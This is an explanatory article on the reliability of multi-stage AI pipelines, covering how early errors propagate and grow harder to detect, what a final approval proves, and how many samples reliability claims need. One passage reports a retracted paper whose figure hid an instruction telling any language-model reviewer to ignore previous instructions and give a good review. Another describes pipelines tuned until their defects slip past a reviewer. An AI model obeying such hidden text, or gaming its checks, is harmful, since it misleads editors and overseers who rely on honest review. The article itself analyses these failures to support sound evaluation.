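# Reliability of multi-stage AI pipelines and the limits of final-output review

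## What a multi-stage AI pipeline is and how its reliability is stated

A multi-stage AI pipeline is a sequence of stages in which each stage works on the previous one's output. A stage may be a call to a large language model (a program that generates text in response to a written prompt), an agent (a language model that can also operate software tools), an ordinary program or a person. In a typical pipeline, one stage copies figures from company filings, another computes growth rates from them, another turns the results into prose, and a person approves the document. Splitting the work lets developers test or replace one stage without changing the others. It also means that all the later stages build on any mistake in the copied figures.

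A handoff is the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. Pipelines differ in what information later stages receive. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied the strictest design, in which only the first stage reads the original problem and each later stage reads only its predecessor's message. Other pipelines pass the whole history along or let every stage consult the sources.

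A defect is a flaw in what a stage passes on that makes the final result wrong for its purpose. It can be a false figure or an omission. In one of the pipelines that Bu and colleagues tested, the first stage listed the quantities in a mathematics problem and the question to answer. With no errors planted, Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, solved 15.0% of the problems when later stages saw only the previous stage's message, and 55.5% when every stage could also see the problem. Much of this loss in accuracy seems to have occurred because a list of numbers can be accurate and still leave out how the numbers relate. In a three-stage version, adding an instruction to keep the stated relationships cut the same model's loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7.0.

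Any check on the work has a catch rate, which is the share of defective items it flags, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items it flags. A defect that passes a check unflagged is an escape, so a check with a catch rate of 60% lets 40% of defective items escape. The denominator matters when interpreting a quoted rate. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) reports a "false positive rate" of 0.4% for a program that compares figures with their sources at each handoff. That is the share of the program's interventions that were mistaken, 1 out of 266. Calculating the false-alarm rate would require the number of sound figures that the program examined.

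Final-output review means approving work based only on the finished product. A stage check happens at a handoff, before the next stage uses the material.

### Three kinds of pipeline

Singh and Pawar built a pipeline of four agents that turns source documents into a report. A Researcher extracts exact figures from companies' filings with the US securities regulator, an Analyst computes yearly changes and ratios from the Researcher's output, and a Writer produces a narrative of 300 to 500 words. A Reviewer then checks whether the narrative is consistent with itself. The Reviewer has no access to the filings, so its check is purely a final-output review.

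A pipeline that runs experiments and writes a paper has stages for choosing a question, writing the experiment, running it, analysing the results and drafting the manuscript. These stages pass along code, data files and tables of results as well as text. A bug in the code that loads the data can be undetectable from the manuscript. Handoffs can also fail when the individual stages are correct. *Imaging-101* (2026), a test of coding agents on problems in scientific imaging, graded an agent's plan, its individual functions and its complete program separately. Some programs failed although both the plan and the functions were correct, because the agent had not kept data shapes and variable names consistent across files. Neither reviewing the plan nor testing each function would have revealed this problem.

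The last kind of pipeline trains and tests a model. People or programs collect data, clean and label it, set part of it aside for testing, train the model on the rest and score it on the test part. The output is the model and a table of scores. If test examples slip into the training data, the scores go up, so a reader who sees only the table may mistake the effect of this defect for good performance.

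### Reliability as a rate

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adopts the engineering definition of reliability: a system is reliable if there is evidence that it performs its intended function dependably, over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. A claim of reliability therefore needs a definition of failure, a range of uses and a body of evidence, and "this pipeline is reliable" includes none of these. A more usable claim would be "on annual filings of listed US manufacturers, with this model version and these prompts, at most 5% of reports contain a materially wrong figure, at 95% confidence."

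The confidence level measures how strongly the test results rule out a defect rate higher than the one claimed. Suppose a pipeline produces defective reports at a true rate *p*. The chance that *n* independent reports are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 5%, a tester who finds no defects needs 59 reports, the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. To claim that *p* is below 1%, the tester needs 299. One good report establishes very little, because even a pipeline that fails nine times in ten sometimes produces one. After a single success, the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is 95%. The calculation also assumes that someone has confirmed each report is sound by checking it against the sources, not just by judging that it reads well.

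It also assumes that the test runs are independent draws from the stated range of uses, which they often are not. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a test by the software company Postman, measured how well AI agents complete long chains of dependent calls to other programs. The longest chains had 20 subtasks and came from only eleven simulated environments, with five runs in each. GPT-5.5 completed 72.7% of them, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 45.5% to 90.9%, because five runs in the same environment provide much less information than runs in five different ones. Treating all 55 runs as independent would have made the interval about half as wide as it should be.

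Running each task several times also reveals failures that an average hides. In the same test, the 19 models completed between 85.4% and 92.3% of the 467 tasks at least once in five attempts, but between 42.2% and 86.1% every time. Judged only by their best attempts, the models would have looked nearly equal. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this consistency by running each task several times and computing (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 0 for a task that succeeds half the time and 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, so it is of little use without the accuracy figure. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which they define to also include robustness to changed conditions and the ability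 to tell when an answer is likely to be wrong.

A rate applies only to the configuration that was tested, and Pan and colleagues call for retesting the affected parts whenever a model, prompt, tool or workflow changes. A rate also does not measure severity. It is the same whether five reports in a hundred contain a misplaced decimal in a footnote or an invented loss. Pan and colleagues therefore estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity.

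### Specification and purpose

Verification means checking work against its specification, while validation means checking that the specification fits the purpose. If the instructions say to use the latest annual filing, verification means checking that the report did so. Validation means checking whether a lender who must decide this month should rely on an annual filing when the company has since published two bad quarters. A report that follows the instructions perfectly can still mislead the lender. It is then defective by the definition above, but comparing it with the instructions will not reveal the defect. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. The resulting action is wrong even though no component seems to have failed on its own.

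Automated pipelines are prone to this because format is the easiest specification to check. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, ran 60 cases based on US consumer complaints through three stages (decision, audit and escalation), first with clean evidence and then with the evidence compressed, partly removed or made contradictory. In all nine comparisons, the stages succeeded less often on the damaged evidence. The share of outputs in the required format rose in all nine, although in three the data are also compatible with no change. Someone checking only the format would have thought the pipeline was improving. The experiment used one model and one run, and its measure of success depended partly on a judgement field in the model's own output, so the sizes of these effects should not be assumed to hold elsewhere.

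### A worked example

A hypothetical pipeline writes financial reports in three stages: extraction, calculation and writing. Each stage independently adds a defect in 5% of runs, and no later stage removes it. A report is free of defects only if no stage adds one, which has a probability of 0.95³ = 0.857. The other 14.3% of reports reach the final reviewer with a defect. Nearly all of these have exactly one, and only 0.7% of all reports have two or more.

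The reviewer sees only the finished report. She catches 60% of the defective reports and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones, so the share of defective reports is lower among those she approves than among those she receives, but it is still well above zero.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Defect rate of each stage | 5% |
| Reports that reach the reviewer defective | 14.3% |
| Reviewer's catch rate | 60% |
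| Reviewer's false-alarm rate | 10% |

Under the multiplication rule that gives the 14.3%, a pipeline of twenty stages that each succeed 95% of the time would produce a sound result in only 36% of runs.

### When multiplying stage rates misleads

The chance that all three stages succeed equals the chance that extraction succeeds, times the chance that calculation succeeds *given* a correct extraction, times the chance that writing succeeds given that both were correct. The rule replaces these conditional chances with success rates measured on each stage alone, so probability theory does not guarantee its result. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a safer form. If stage *j* fails with probability at most δⱼ from every correct state that the earlier stages might pass to it, then all stages succeed with probability at least the product of the terms (1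 − δⱼ), which is never smaller than 1 minus the sum of the δⱼ. A success rate averaged over standalone test inputs does not provide this guarantee, because the inputs that earlier stages actually produce may be harder.

In the invented pipeline, the three 5% defect rates add up to 15%. If those rates hold inside the pipeline, at most 15% of reports have a defect, however the stages depend on one another. The minimum is 5%, which occurs if the three defects always appear in the same reports. If the defects are independent, the share is close to 15%.

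In real pipelines, stages often share causes of error. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) uses the product of the stages' reliabilities only as a reference point, because one wrong classification in a tax calculation can bias the jurisdiction, rate and exemptions that later steps work out. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorted failed runs of multi-agent systems by which of four stages showed a fault, and found faults in at least two stages in 67% of them. High fault rates alone would produce some overlap, but the failed runs averaged 2.2 faulty stages, and if the faults had been independent, all four would have occurred together in at most about 9% of those runs. The observed share was 21.8%. When faults cluster in this way, more runs are entirely free of faults than the product predicts. Shared causes are much more harmful between a stage and its checker,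 because the checker then tends to miss the stage's errors.

Wan and colleagues tested the rule by measuring how often models completed each subtask on its own, multiplying the rates, and comparing the product with results on chains of subtasks. For chains of two, the product was 84.3% and the models achieved 84.4%. For chains of 20, the product was 41.4% and the models achieved 74.4%. This is good evidence against using the product as a forecast, but weaker evidence that long chains are safe. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not require every intermediate step to be right, and the study does not separate that part from real correlation between steps. Pan and colleagues conclude that nobody should multiply component reliabilities unless evidence supports conditional independence. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proposes a statistical certificate for chains of agents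 that does not assume conditional independence.

Later stages also repair some errors, which the rule does not account for. When Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures after the first stage and ran the pipeline with no checks, 60.7% of them survived into the final report. Later stages had corrected the rest, dropped them or reworded them so that the matching program could not detect them. In *Imaging-101*, Claude Opus 4.6 still produced a working program in 14.3% of tasks when its plan was wrong, compared with 44.8% when the plan was correct.

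Later stages may repair few of the errors they receive. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, followed answers to multiple-choice questions through a planner, an executor and a critic. Depending on the model and role, the later stages repaired wrong answers at rates of 1.3% to 10.0% and spoiled correct ones at rates of 0.25% to 1.9%. It is unclear what these are percentages of, and the models are now old. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, studied models that revised an earlier answer after debating other models or rereading their own work. The new answer was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases, almost always because a different wrong answer had replaced the original one. In Rahman's experiment, the audit stage recognised the damaged evidence every time its output was readable, but the escalation stage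 after it recovered none of those cases. A designer who relies on later stages to repair errors needs to measure how often they do so, because a stage can detect an error without correcting it.

A stage that does well on clean input may do badly on flawed input. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) planted one wrong intermediate result in the first stage of a four-stage pipeline that solved arithmetic word problems. Across four small open models, the pipeline kept between 23% and 67% of the accuracy it had without the fault. Llama-3.1-8B kept 67%, but it solved only a fifth of the problems even without the fault, so its accuracy had little room to fall. With Qwen3-14B, the fault cut accuracy from 57% to 21%. When the three later stages could also see the original problem, accuracy with the fault rose to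 60%, because those stages could work out the answer afresh.

The 95% success rates in the hypothetical pipeline apply when each stage receives correct material. They don't measure how the calculation and writing stages handle a wrong figure. To measure that, a tester needs a second set of runs with faults planted upstream.

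## How an early defect becomes hard to see

Planting faults upstream also lets a tester measure how easy each fault is to see at later stages of the pipeline. This matters because a reviewer's catch rate depends on the form a defect has taken by the time they see it. The reviewer in the worked example caught 60% of defective reports, but someone who catches most wrong numbers in a table may catch far fewer of the wrong conclusions drawn from them.

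### From a cost figure to a conclusion

Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold, the amount the company spent to produce what it sold. The correct figure in their example is $63.1 billion, but the Researcher agent reports $71.2 billion. At this point the defect is a single labelled number, and anyone who checks it against the right line of the filing can see that it is wrong.

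The Analyst then calculates that costs rose 8.3% over the year. To check this percentage, a person has to find the costs for both years and redo the division. The error may also have reversed the direction of the change. In this example, an 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, and the correct change from that base would be a fall of about 4%.

The Writer uses the calculation to write that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds", with costs up 8.3% to $71.2 billion because of supply chain disruptions. The figure now comes with a cause, so a reader who remembers that manufacturers had supply problems has less reason to question it.

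Finally, the Reviewer approves the text as well structured and soundly reasoned. Its consistency check finds nothing wrong because the percentage and the explanation both come from the same wrong figure. Consistency checks are weakest against errors like this one, which enter before the other numbers are calculated. A later error would be easier to catch. If the Writer had misprinted 8.3% as 3.8%, the percentage would contradict the dollar amounts in any report that gave them for both years.

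### Missing sources and trusted inputs

An early defect can become hard to see when a pipeline loses provenance, the link from a claim in the output back to its source. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, each agent receives only the text its predecessor wrote, with no page references and no indication of how certain any figure is. After the first handoff, a figure misread from the wrong column looks the same as one copied correctly. Handoffs can also hide omissions. If a pipeline that writes research papers discards some of the data and the manuscript does not mention it, nobody reading the manuscript can question that decision.

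Asking a model to restore a missing source afterwards is risky. A wrong reference can be more harmful than a missing one, because it suggests that someone has already traced the claim. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026), which presents a test for AI assistants, reports that GPT-5.5 was asked to identify the code change behind a particular function in Python and gave a plausible-looking identifier that belonged to a different change. Claude Opus 4.7 failed on the same kind of task, although its answers were often closer to the desired form. These are individual failures and do not show how often such errors occur.

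The next stage also tends to take its input as given. Sometimes the pipeline's design gives it no way to check. The Analyst, for example, has nothing to compare the $71.2 billion with. Giving later stages the original material helps, as Bu and colleagues found with arithmetic problems, but a model can follow a wrong answer even when it has the information needed to find the right one.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested this by adding a user's incorrect suggestion to otherwise complete problems. Averaged over GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the suggestion lowered accuracy by 45% on coding problems and 39% on problems about shapes. The model had already failed each coding problem once, so the effect may be smaller on easier work. A user's suggestion also differs from an upstream stage's output, although in both cases a wrong answer reaches the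 model through its prompt.

A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows signs of the same problem. *MS-Eval* (2026) compared agents that did a whole job alone with agents that delegated parts of it to sub-agents. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded alone but failed when it delegated. The study labels the dominant pattern in these cases "delegated failure propagation", which suggests that a sub-agent's failure carried over into the main agent's work.

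### Detectability measured stage by stage

Singh and Pawar's first experiment measured the combined effect of these mechanisms. They took 140 questions from FinanceBench, a public set of questions with known numerical answers about real company filings, and ran them through the four agents. Immediately after the Researcher's stage, a program planted two or three errors per question, 346 in total. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

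They then applied two detectors separately to the output of every stage. One was a model judge, GPT-4o, which was instructed to act as a financial auditor and look for suspicious claims without access to any sources. The other was a numeric matcher, an ordinary program that compared the figures in the text with the correct answers, excerpts from the filings and the Researcher's original output. It accepted differences of up to 1%.

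| Output examined | Caught by the judge | Caught by the matcher | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The judge, much like a person who receives only the finished report, missed about half the planted errors by the last stage. The matcher had the correct answers throughout, yet its catch rate fell by 24.8 percentage points. At the last stage, 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) escaped both the judge and the matcher.

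Calculation lowered the catch rates more than writing the narrative did. Between the Researcher's output and the Analyst's, the judge's catch rate fell by 11.6 points and the matcher's by 18.8. They fell by another 7.2 and 8.1 points between the analysis and the narrative. The Reviewer's stage made little difference to either.

The 23.7% figure probably overstates how many errors were hidden in the final text, because some may have already been removed. In a separate experiment with a different model, Singh and Pawar tracked the planted values and found that, without any checks, 92.2% remained after the Analyst's stage and 65.9% after the Writer's. A program cannot match a number that the Writer has left out. However, omitting a wrong figure makes the report safe only if the Writer also omits everything calculated from it. The experiments do not distinguish harmless omissions from cases where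 a wrong percentage or conclusion remained.

Singh and Pawar say that every planted error was detectable at the first stage, but in their data 2.3% of the errors in the Researcher's output escaped both detectors. They also describe the loss of detectability as nearly irreversible, but their table following individual errors through the pipeline shows that 19 escaped both detectors at one or more early stages and were still caught in the final text. No error escaped both detectors at all four stages.

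Singh and Pawar tried four other models as judges on the Researcher's output, where the errors were easiest to find. Catch rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger and newer model. The models caught 71% to 98% of the wrong percentages but only 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. A changed percentage often looks absurd, whereas a cost figure that is an eighth too high can be believable for a large manufacturer. Without the filing, even a very capable judge has little to check the figures against. Singh and Pawar project that the best model's catch rate would fall to between 60% and 65% by the final stage, but they did not measure this, and the projection assumes that a stronger judge loses accuracy in the same way as GPT-4o.

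Several other limits affect how widely the percentages apply. The errors were artificial and all at least 5%, although smaller errors are probably harder to notice. All four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The pipeline was a single straight chain that passed free text, so the results may not hold for branching pipelines or for handoffs that carry figures in fixed fields with their sources attached. Singh and Pawar give no false-alarm rate for the judge, so it is unclear how many correct figures it flagged. The work appeared at a conference workshop, where peer review is usually lighter than at the main conference. The explanation for why a calculated figure is harder to check than a copied one does not depend on these details. The paper's later test of where to place checks uses the same pipeline design and the same planted errors.

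### Damage from repeated editing

Defects can also enter a document that was correct at the start. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with DELEGATE-52, a test using documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Grading a long series of edits is difficult because someone normally has to prepare a correct version of the document after every step. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using edits that can be undone.

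One of their documents is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation. The model first receives an instruction to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it receives an instruction to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original. Each such pair of edits is a round trip, and the main experiment chained ten of them, making 20 edits in total. The models also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but unnecessary documents. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process.)

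For every field, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that extracts the document's contents and scores how similar they are to the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, while changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it considerably. A loss of 25% therefore means a drop of 25 points on a weighted scale, not quite the same as damage to a quarter of the words. IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* reported that the best models corrupted data about a quarter of the time, which is also different from a 25-point drop.

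The test covered 19 models, which lost half of their score on average after 20 edits. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25%. The table shows these three and three weaker models. A large failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large failure by edit 20 |
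|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

Models typically preserved almost everything in some round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These large failures account for about 80% of all the damage. The average scores hide this pattern because they fall smoothly, as if each edit damaged the document a little. A spot check can also easily miss the damage. Only 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a large failure in the first round trip, so a tester who stopped there would usually have found nothing seriously wrong.

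A short test is also a poor guide to how a model will perform over a long series of edits. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after the first round trip. Compounding that score over ten round trips would predict about 40 for both, but GPT-5 finished at 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 at 64.1.

Weaker models damaged documents mostly by deleting content, whereas the best models did so mostly by altering it. In the IT Brew article, Shanti Greene, head of data science at the software company AnswerRocket, recommends comparing word counts for documents that should not change. That would reveal a deleted page but could easily miss a changed amount in a ledger. Laban and colleagues also tried several general-purpose comparison methods, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, but none explained more than 25% of the variation in the scores from their specialised programs.

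Longer documents made the damage worse. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. More editing also made the damage worse, and after 100 edits its score had fallen to 58.7 in the main setting. Removing the unnecessary documents made a difference of only 0.4 points after two edits, but after 20 edits it raised the score from 71.5 to 77.8. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, caused more damage than local changes.

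Results varied greatly by field. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved at least 98% of the score over the full series, the level Laban and colleagues count as ready for delegation. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached this level in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools to read files, write files and run code. All four did worse than they had without the tools, by an average of 6 points. The tools gave the models much more text to process. Running code also let the models edit a document with a search-and-replace command instead of rewriting all of it, but even GPT-5.4 rewrote files directly about half the time.

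Microsoft's later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the experiment as a deliberate stress test of long delegated work with little human checking. The experiment does not measure a model's overall capability, whether the model completed a user's task or whether the user was satisfied. The note gives a loss of under 1% for Python and 19% to 34% for strong models, which corresponds to the range between the best and the fifth-best model in the paper. According to the note, the experiment's tools were basic, and commercial products can reduce the damage by adding checks and specialised software. This is plausible, but the note includes no measurements of such products.

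The results also cover only models available by March 2026. The tested version of GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, while that of GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. Later models may well do better, so someone assessing a current pipeline should run the round-trip test on the model and documents it uses. The test requires edits that can be undone and a program that compares the contents, but no answer key.

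### A model's own earlier errors

In Laban and colleagues' experiment, each edit took place in a new session, so the model received the damaged document but no record of how it was damaged. Many agents instead keep a growing history of their own work. Errors in that history can make further errors more likely, even when the task does not get harder.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best model tested without written reasoning had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would have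 about an even chance of completing 69 turns without one.

A model's accuracy might fall over many turns because the history grows longer or because it contains errors. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake could not make a new turn wrong simply by carrying over. Longer histories lowered accuracy somewhat, but very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history had no errors. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further in both small and large models, and more errors lowered it more.

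With reasoning switched on, so that they wrote out their working before answering, the Qwen3 models kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every previous answer was wrong. Their working did not refer back to the earlier answers. For models without reasoning, removing the history helped, but telling them to check their own answers only partly helped.

Reasoning does not always give this protection. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem with one or two incorrect solutions, told them to verify each solution, and then asked for a new answer. Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on one set of problems when given a single incorrect solution. Stronger models were far less affected. Across four sets, one incorrect solution changed GPT-5's accuracy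 by +1.2 to −6.3 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 0 to −3.9. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so changes this small could be due to chance.

The two studies are compatible. In the running-total task, a model could ignore its past answers and still do the next addition. Cheng and colleagues required the model to read and assess the incorrect work, most of which came from other models. A later stage in a pipeline is usually closer to the model in Cheng and colleagues' study, because it has to read the earlier stage's output.

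Accuracy still fell substantially on most of the benchmarks when the model was told that the solution was wrong. To see what models took from the wrong solutions, Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of answers to a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Answers written after the model saw an incorrect solution resembled that solution more closely than answers written from scratch did. A later stage can thus produce an answer that looks new but follows the same faulty method. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy declined with each round of revising its own work, whereas taking a majority vote over separate attempts improved accuracy.

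A record of a failed action can have a similar effect. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied agents that use small language models to issue commands to software tools. It reports that once a failed command and its error message were in the history, the models issued exactly the same command again on 19% of items, even though they had never chosen it before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the command's text in the history, and the content of the error message made little difference. Storing error messages in the history therefore does not guarantee that an agent will act on them.

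The most direct evidence for a model from 2026 comes from Nam and colleagues, whose tests included Claude Sonnet 4.6. They inserted five incorrect answers into a conversation as if the model had given them. Accuracy fell by 36% on coding and by about the same amount on problems about shapes. These figures are averages over Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two older models, so they do not isolate the effect on Sonnet 4.6.

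Nam and colleagues also tested seven small open models on difficult four-option multiple-choice questions. After the same wrong answer had appeared ten times in the conversation, between 75% and 99% of the models' wrong answers matched it, compared with the third expected from choosing at random among the three wrong options. The models' answers also became more uniform. Gemma 2 9B had varied its answers when it saw each question on its own, but now gave essentially the same answer in all 50 attempts at a question.

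This uniformity can mislead anyone who tests a stage by running it several times and treating agreement as a sign of correctness. If every run starts from the same contaminated history, the runs may agree because they all repeat its error. The tester would be more likely to notice the error if some runs started from the original sources, without the history.

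## What a final approval proves

A final approval is evidence that the product is sound, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how strong that evidence is. The calculation needs the defect rate before review (*d*), the reviewer's catch rate (*c*) and the false-alarm rate (*f*). A defective item gets approval with probability 1 − *c* and a sound one with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that an approved item is defective is

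*d*(1 − *c*) / [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)].

In the running example, about 143 of every 1,000 reports reach the reviewer with a defect and 857 are sound. She catches 86 of the defective reports and approves the other 57. She also rejects 86 sound reports and approves 771. Of the 828 reports she approves, 57 (6.9%) are defective, compared with 14.3% of the reports she receives. Half of the reports she rejects are sound.

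Approval multiplies the odds of a defect by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*), which is 0.44 here. If the catch rate equals the false-alarm rate, the factor is 1 and approval is no evidence. The chance of a defect after approval also depends heavily on the defect rate before review. The table shows this for a false-alarm rate of 10%, and its last row is the twenty-stage pipeline from earlier.

| Defective before review | Defective after approval, 20% catch rate | 60% catch rate | 95% catch rate |
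|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| 14.3% | 12.9% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| 64% | 61% | 44% | 9% |

The phrase "reviewed by an expert" thus means little to someone who does not know how many of the reports the expert received were defective. To get the example's approved reports down to 1% defective, the reviewer would have to catch about 94.5% of the defective ones. The pipeline could also reach 1% if her catch rate stayed the same and each of the three stages cut its defect rate from 5% to about 0.75%. Measured catch rates vary with the task and the kind of defect.

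### When the pipeline adapts to the reviewer

A reviewer's catch rate also depends on the kinds of defects in the output, and these can change. Developers keep the prompts and models whose output is approved most often. Output can be approved more often because it has fewer defects or because its defects are harder to see, and the approval record looks the same in both cases.

Suppose such tuning lowers the example reviewer's catch rate to 20% and leaves everything else unchanged. Then 12.9% of the reports she approves are defective, barely less than the 14.3% before review. Her approval rate rises from 83% to 89%, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in quality.

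This can happen without intent to deceive. A pipeline might respond to a rejection by rewording the report without fixing the defect, and be allowed to submit each report up to three times. If the reviewer judges each version independently, she rejects a defective report all three times with probability 0.6³, so her effective catch rate is 21.6%. Her effective false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, and 11.5% of approved reports are defective. If the pipeline instead reran each rejected report from the start, the defective share of approved reports would stay at 6.9%. Revisions that repaired the defect would lower it further. To find out which of these is happening, someone has to compare reports approved before and after the tuning with their sources.

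Some authors deliberately target the reviewer. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper with text hidden in one of its figures, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The text was an instruction for any language model reading the paper to ignore its previous instructions and give a good review. The publisher retracted the paper. The article does not establish that the hidden text changed a review, but an instruction like this could raise a paper's chance of approval without making the paper sounder.

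### How many approved samples a claim needs

Someone who does not know the catch rate can measure the share of defective reports directly, by checking a random sample of approved reports against their sources. If the check finds no defects, the sample must contain at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) reports to show with 95% confidence that this share is below *p*. This is the earlier calculation solved for *n*, and for small *p* it is close to 3/*p*.

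The formula assumes that the person checking the sample finds every defect. If she catches only a fraction *c* of them, she finds a defect in a sampled report with probability *cp* instead of *p*, so the sample has to be correspondingly larger.

| Claim about approved reports | Sample if the check finds every defect | If it finds 60% | If it finds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% defective | 59 | 99 | 299 |
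| Under 1% defective | 299 | 498 | 1,497 |
| Under 0.1% defective | 2,995 | 4,992 | 14,978 |

The relevant catch rate is for defects that the first review missed. A reviewer who rereads her approved reports the same way as before will probably miss most of the same defects again. Her catch rate could be close to zero, and then no realistic sample would be large enough. The second check has to use something the first one lacked, such as the company filings.

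These sample sizes are minimums. If the check finds one defect, supporting "under 1%" takes 473 reports instead of 299. A pipeline can also fail the test when the claim is true. If its true defect rate is 0.5%, half the claimed limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing 299 reports without a defect.

Repeated testing can let an unreliable pipeline pass by chance. Suppose a team changes a prompt after each failed test and tries again with 299 new reports, but the changes have no effect and the true error rate stays at 1%. Over twenty attempts, the team has a 64% chance of getting at least one test with no errors. Anyone judging a successful test should therefore ask how many tests came before it.

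This arithmetic applies only to reports like those in the sample. If the 299 reports all concerned manufacturers and a fifth of later reports concern banks, whose accounts have a different layout, the sample contains no information about that fifth. A 10% defect rate on banks would produce an overall rate of 2% even if every other report were perfect. The safest sample comes from actual use, including the long and unusual cases, and the tester needs a new one when the mix of cases changes.

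### Failure rates too low to test

Each tenfold reduction in the claimed defect rate requires about ten times as many samples. To support a claim of fewer than one defect in a million reports, a tester would need about 3 million reports without a defect. An AI pipeline might produce that many fairly cheaply, but checking them against their sources, at half an hour each, would take one person more than 800 working years.

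Engineers who build safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. A common target for the most serious failures in civil aircraft is one per billion flight hours. Showing this at 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 342 years, and any change to the software could require starting again.

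Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot show that such software is as reliable as it needs to be. They found that reliability growth models, which project a future failure rate from the failures recorded as engineers find and fix faults, still require excessive testing. They also considered fault-tolerant software, which runs several separately programmed versions so that if one fails, another can still produce the right result. Calculating its reliability by multiplying the failure rates assumes that the versions fail independently, and the testing needed to confirm this at such low rates is also impractical.

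Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, distinguished achieving a required level of dependability from demonstrating it, and argued that demonstration is more often the obstacle. A system might fail only once in a billion hours without anyone being able to show that it does.

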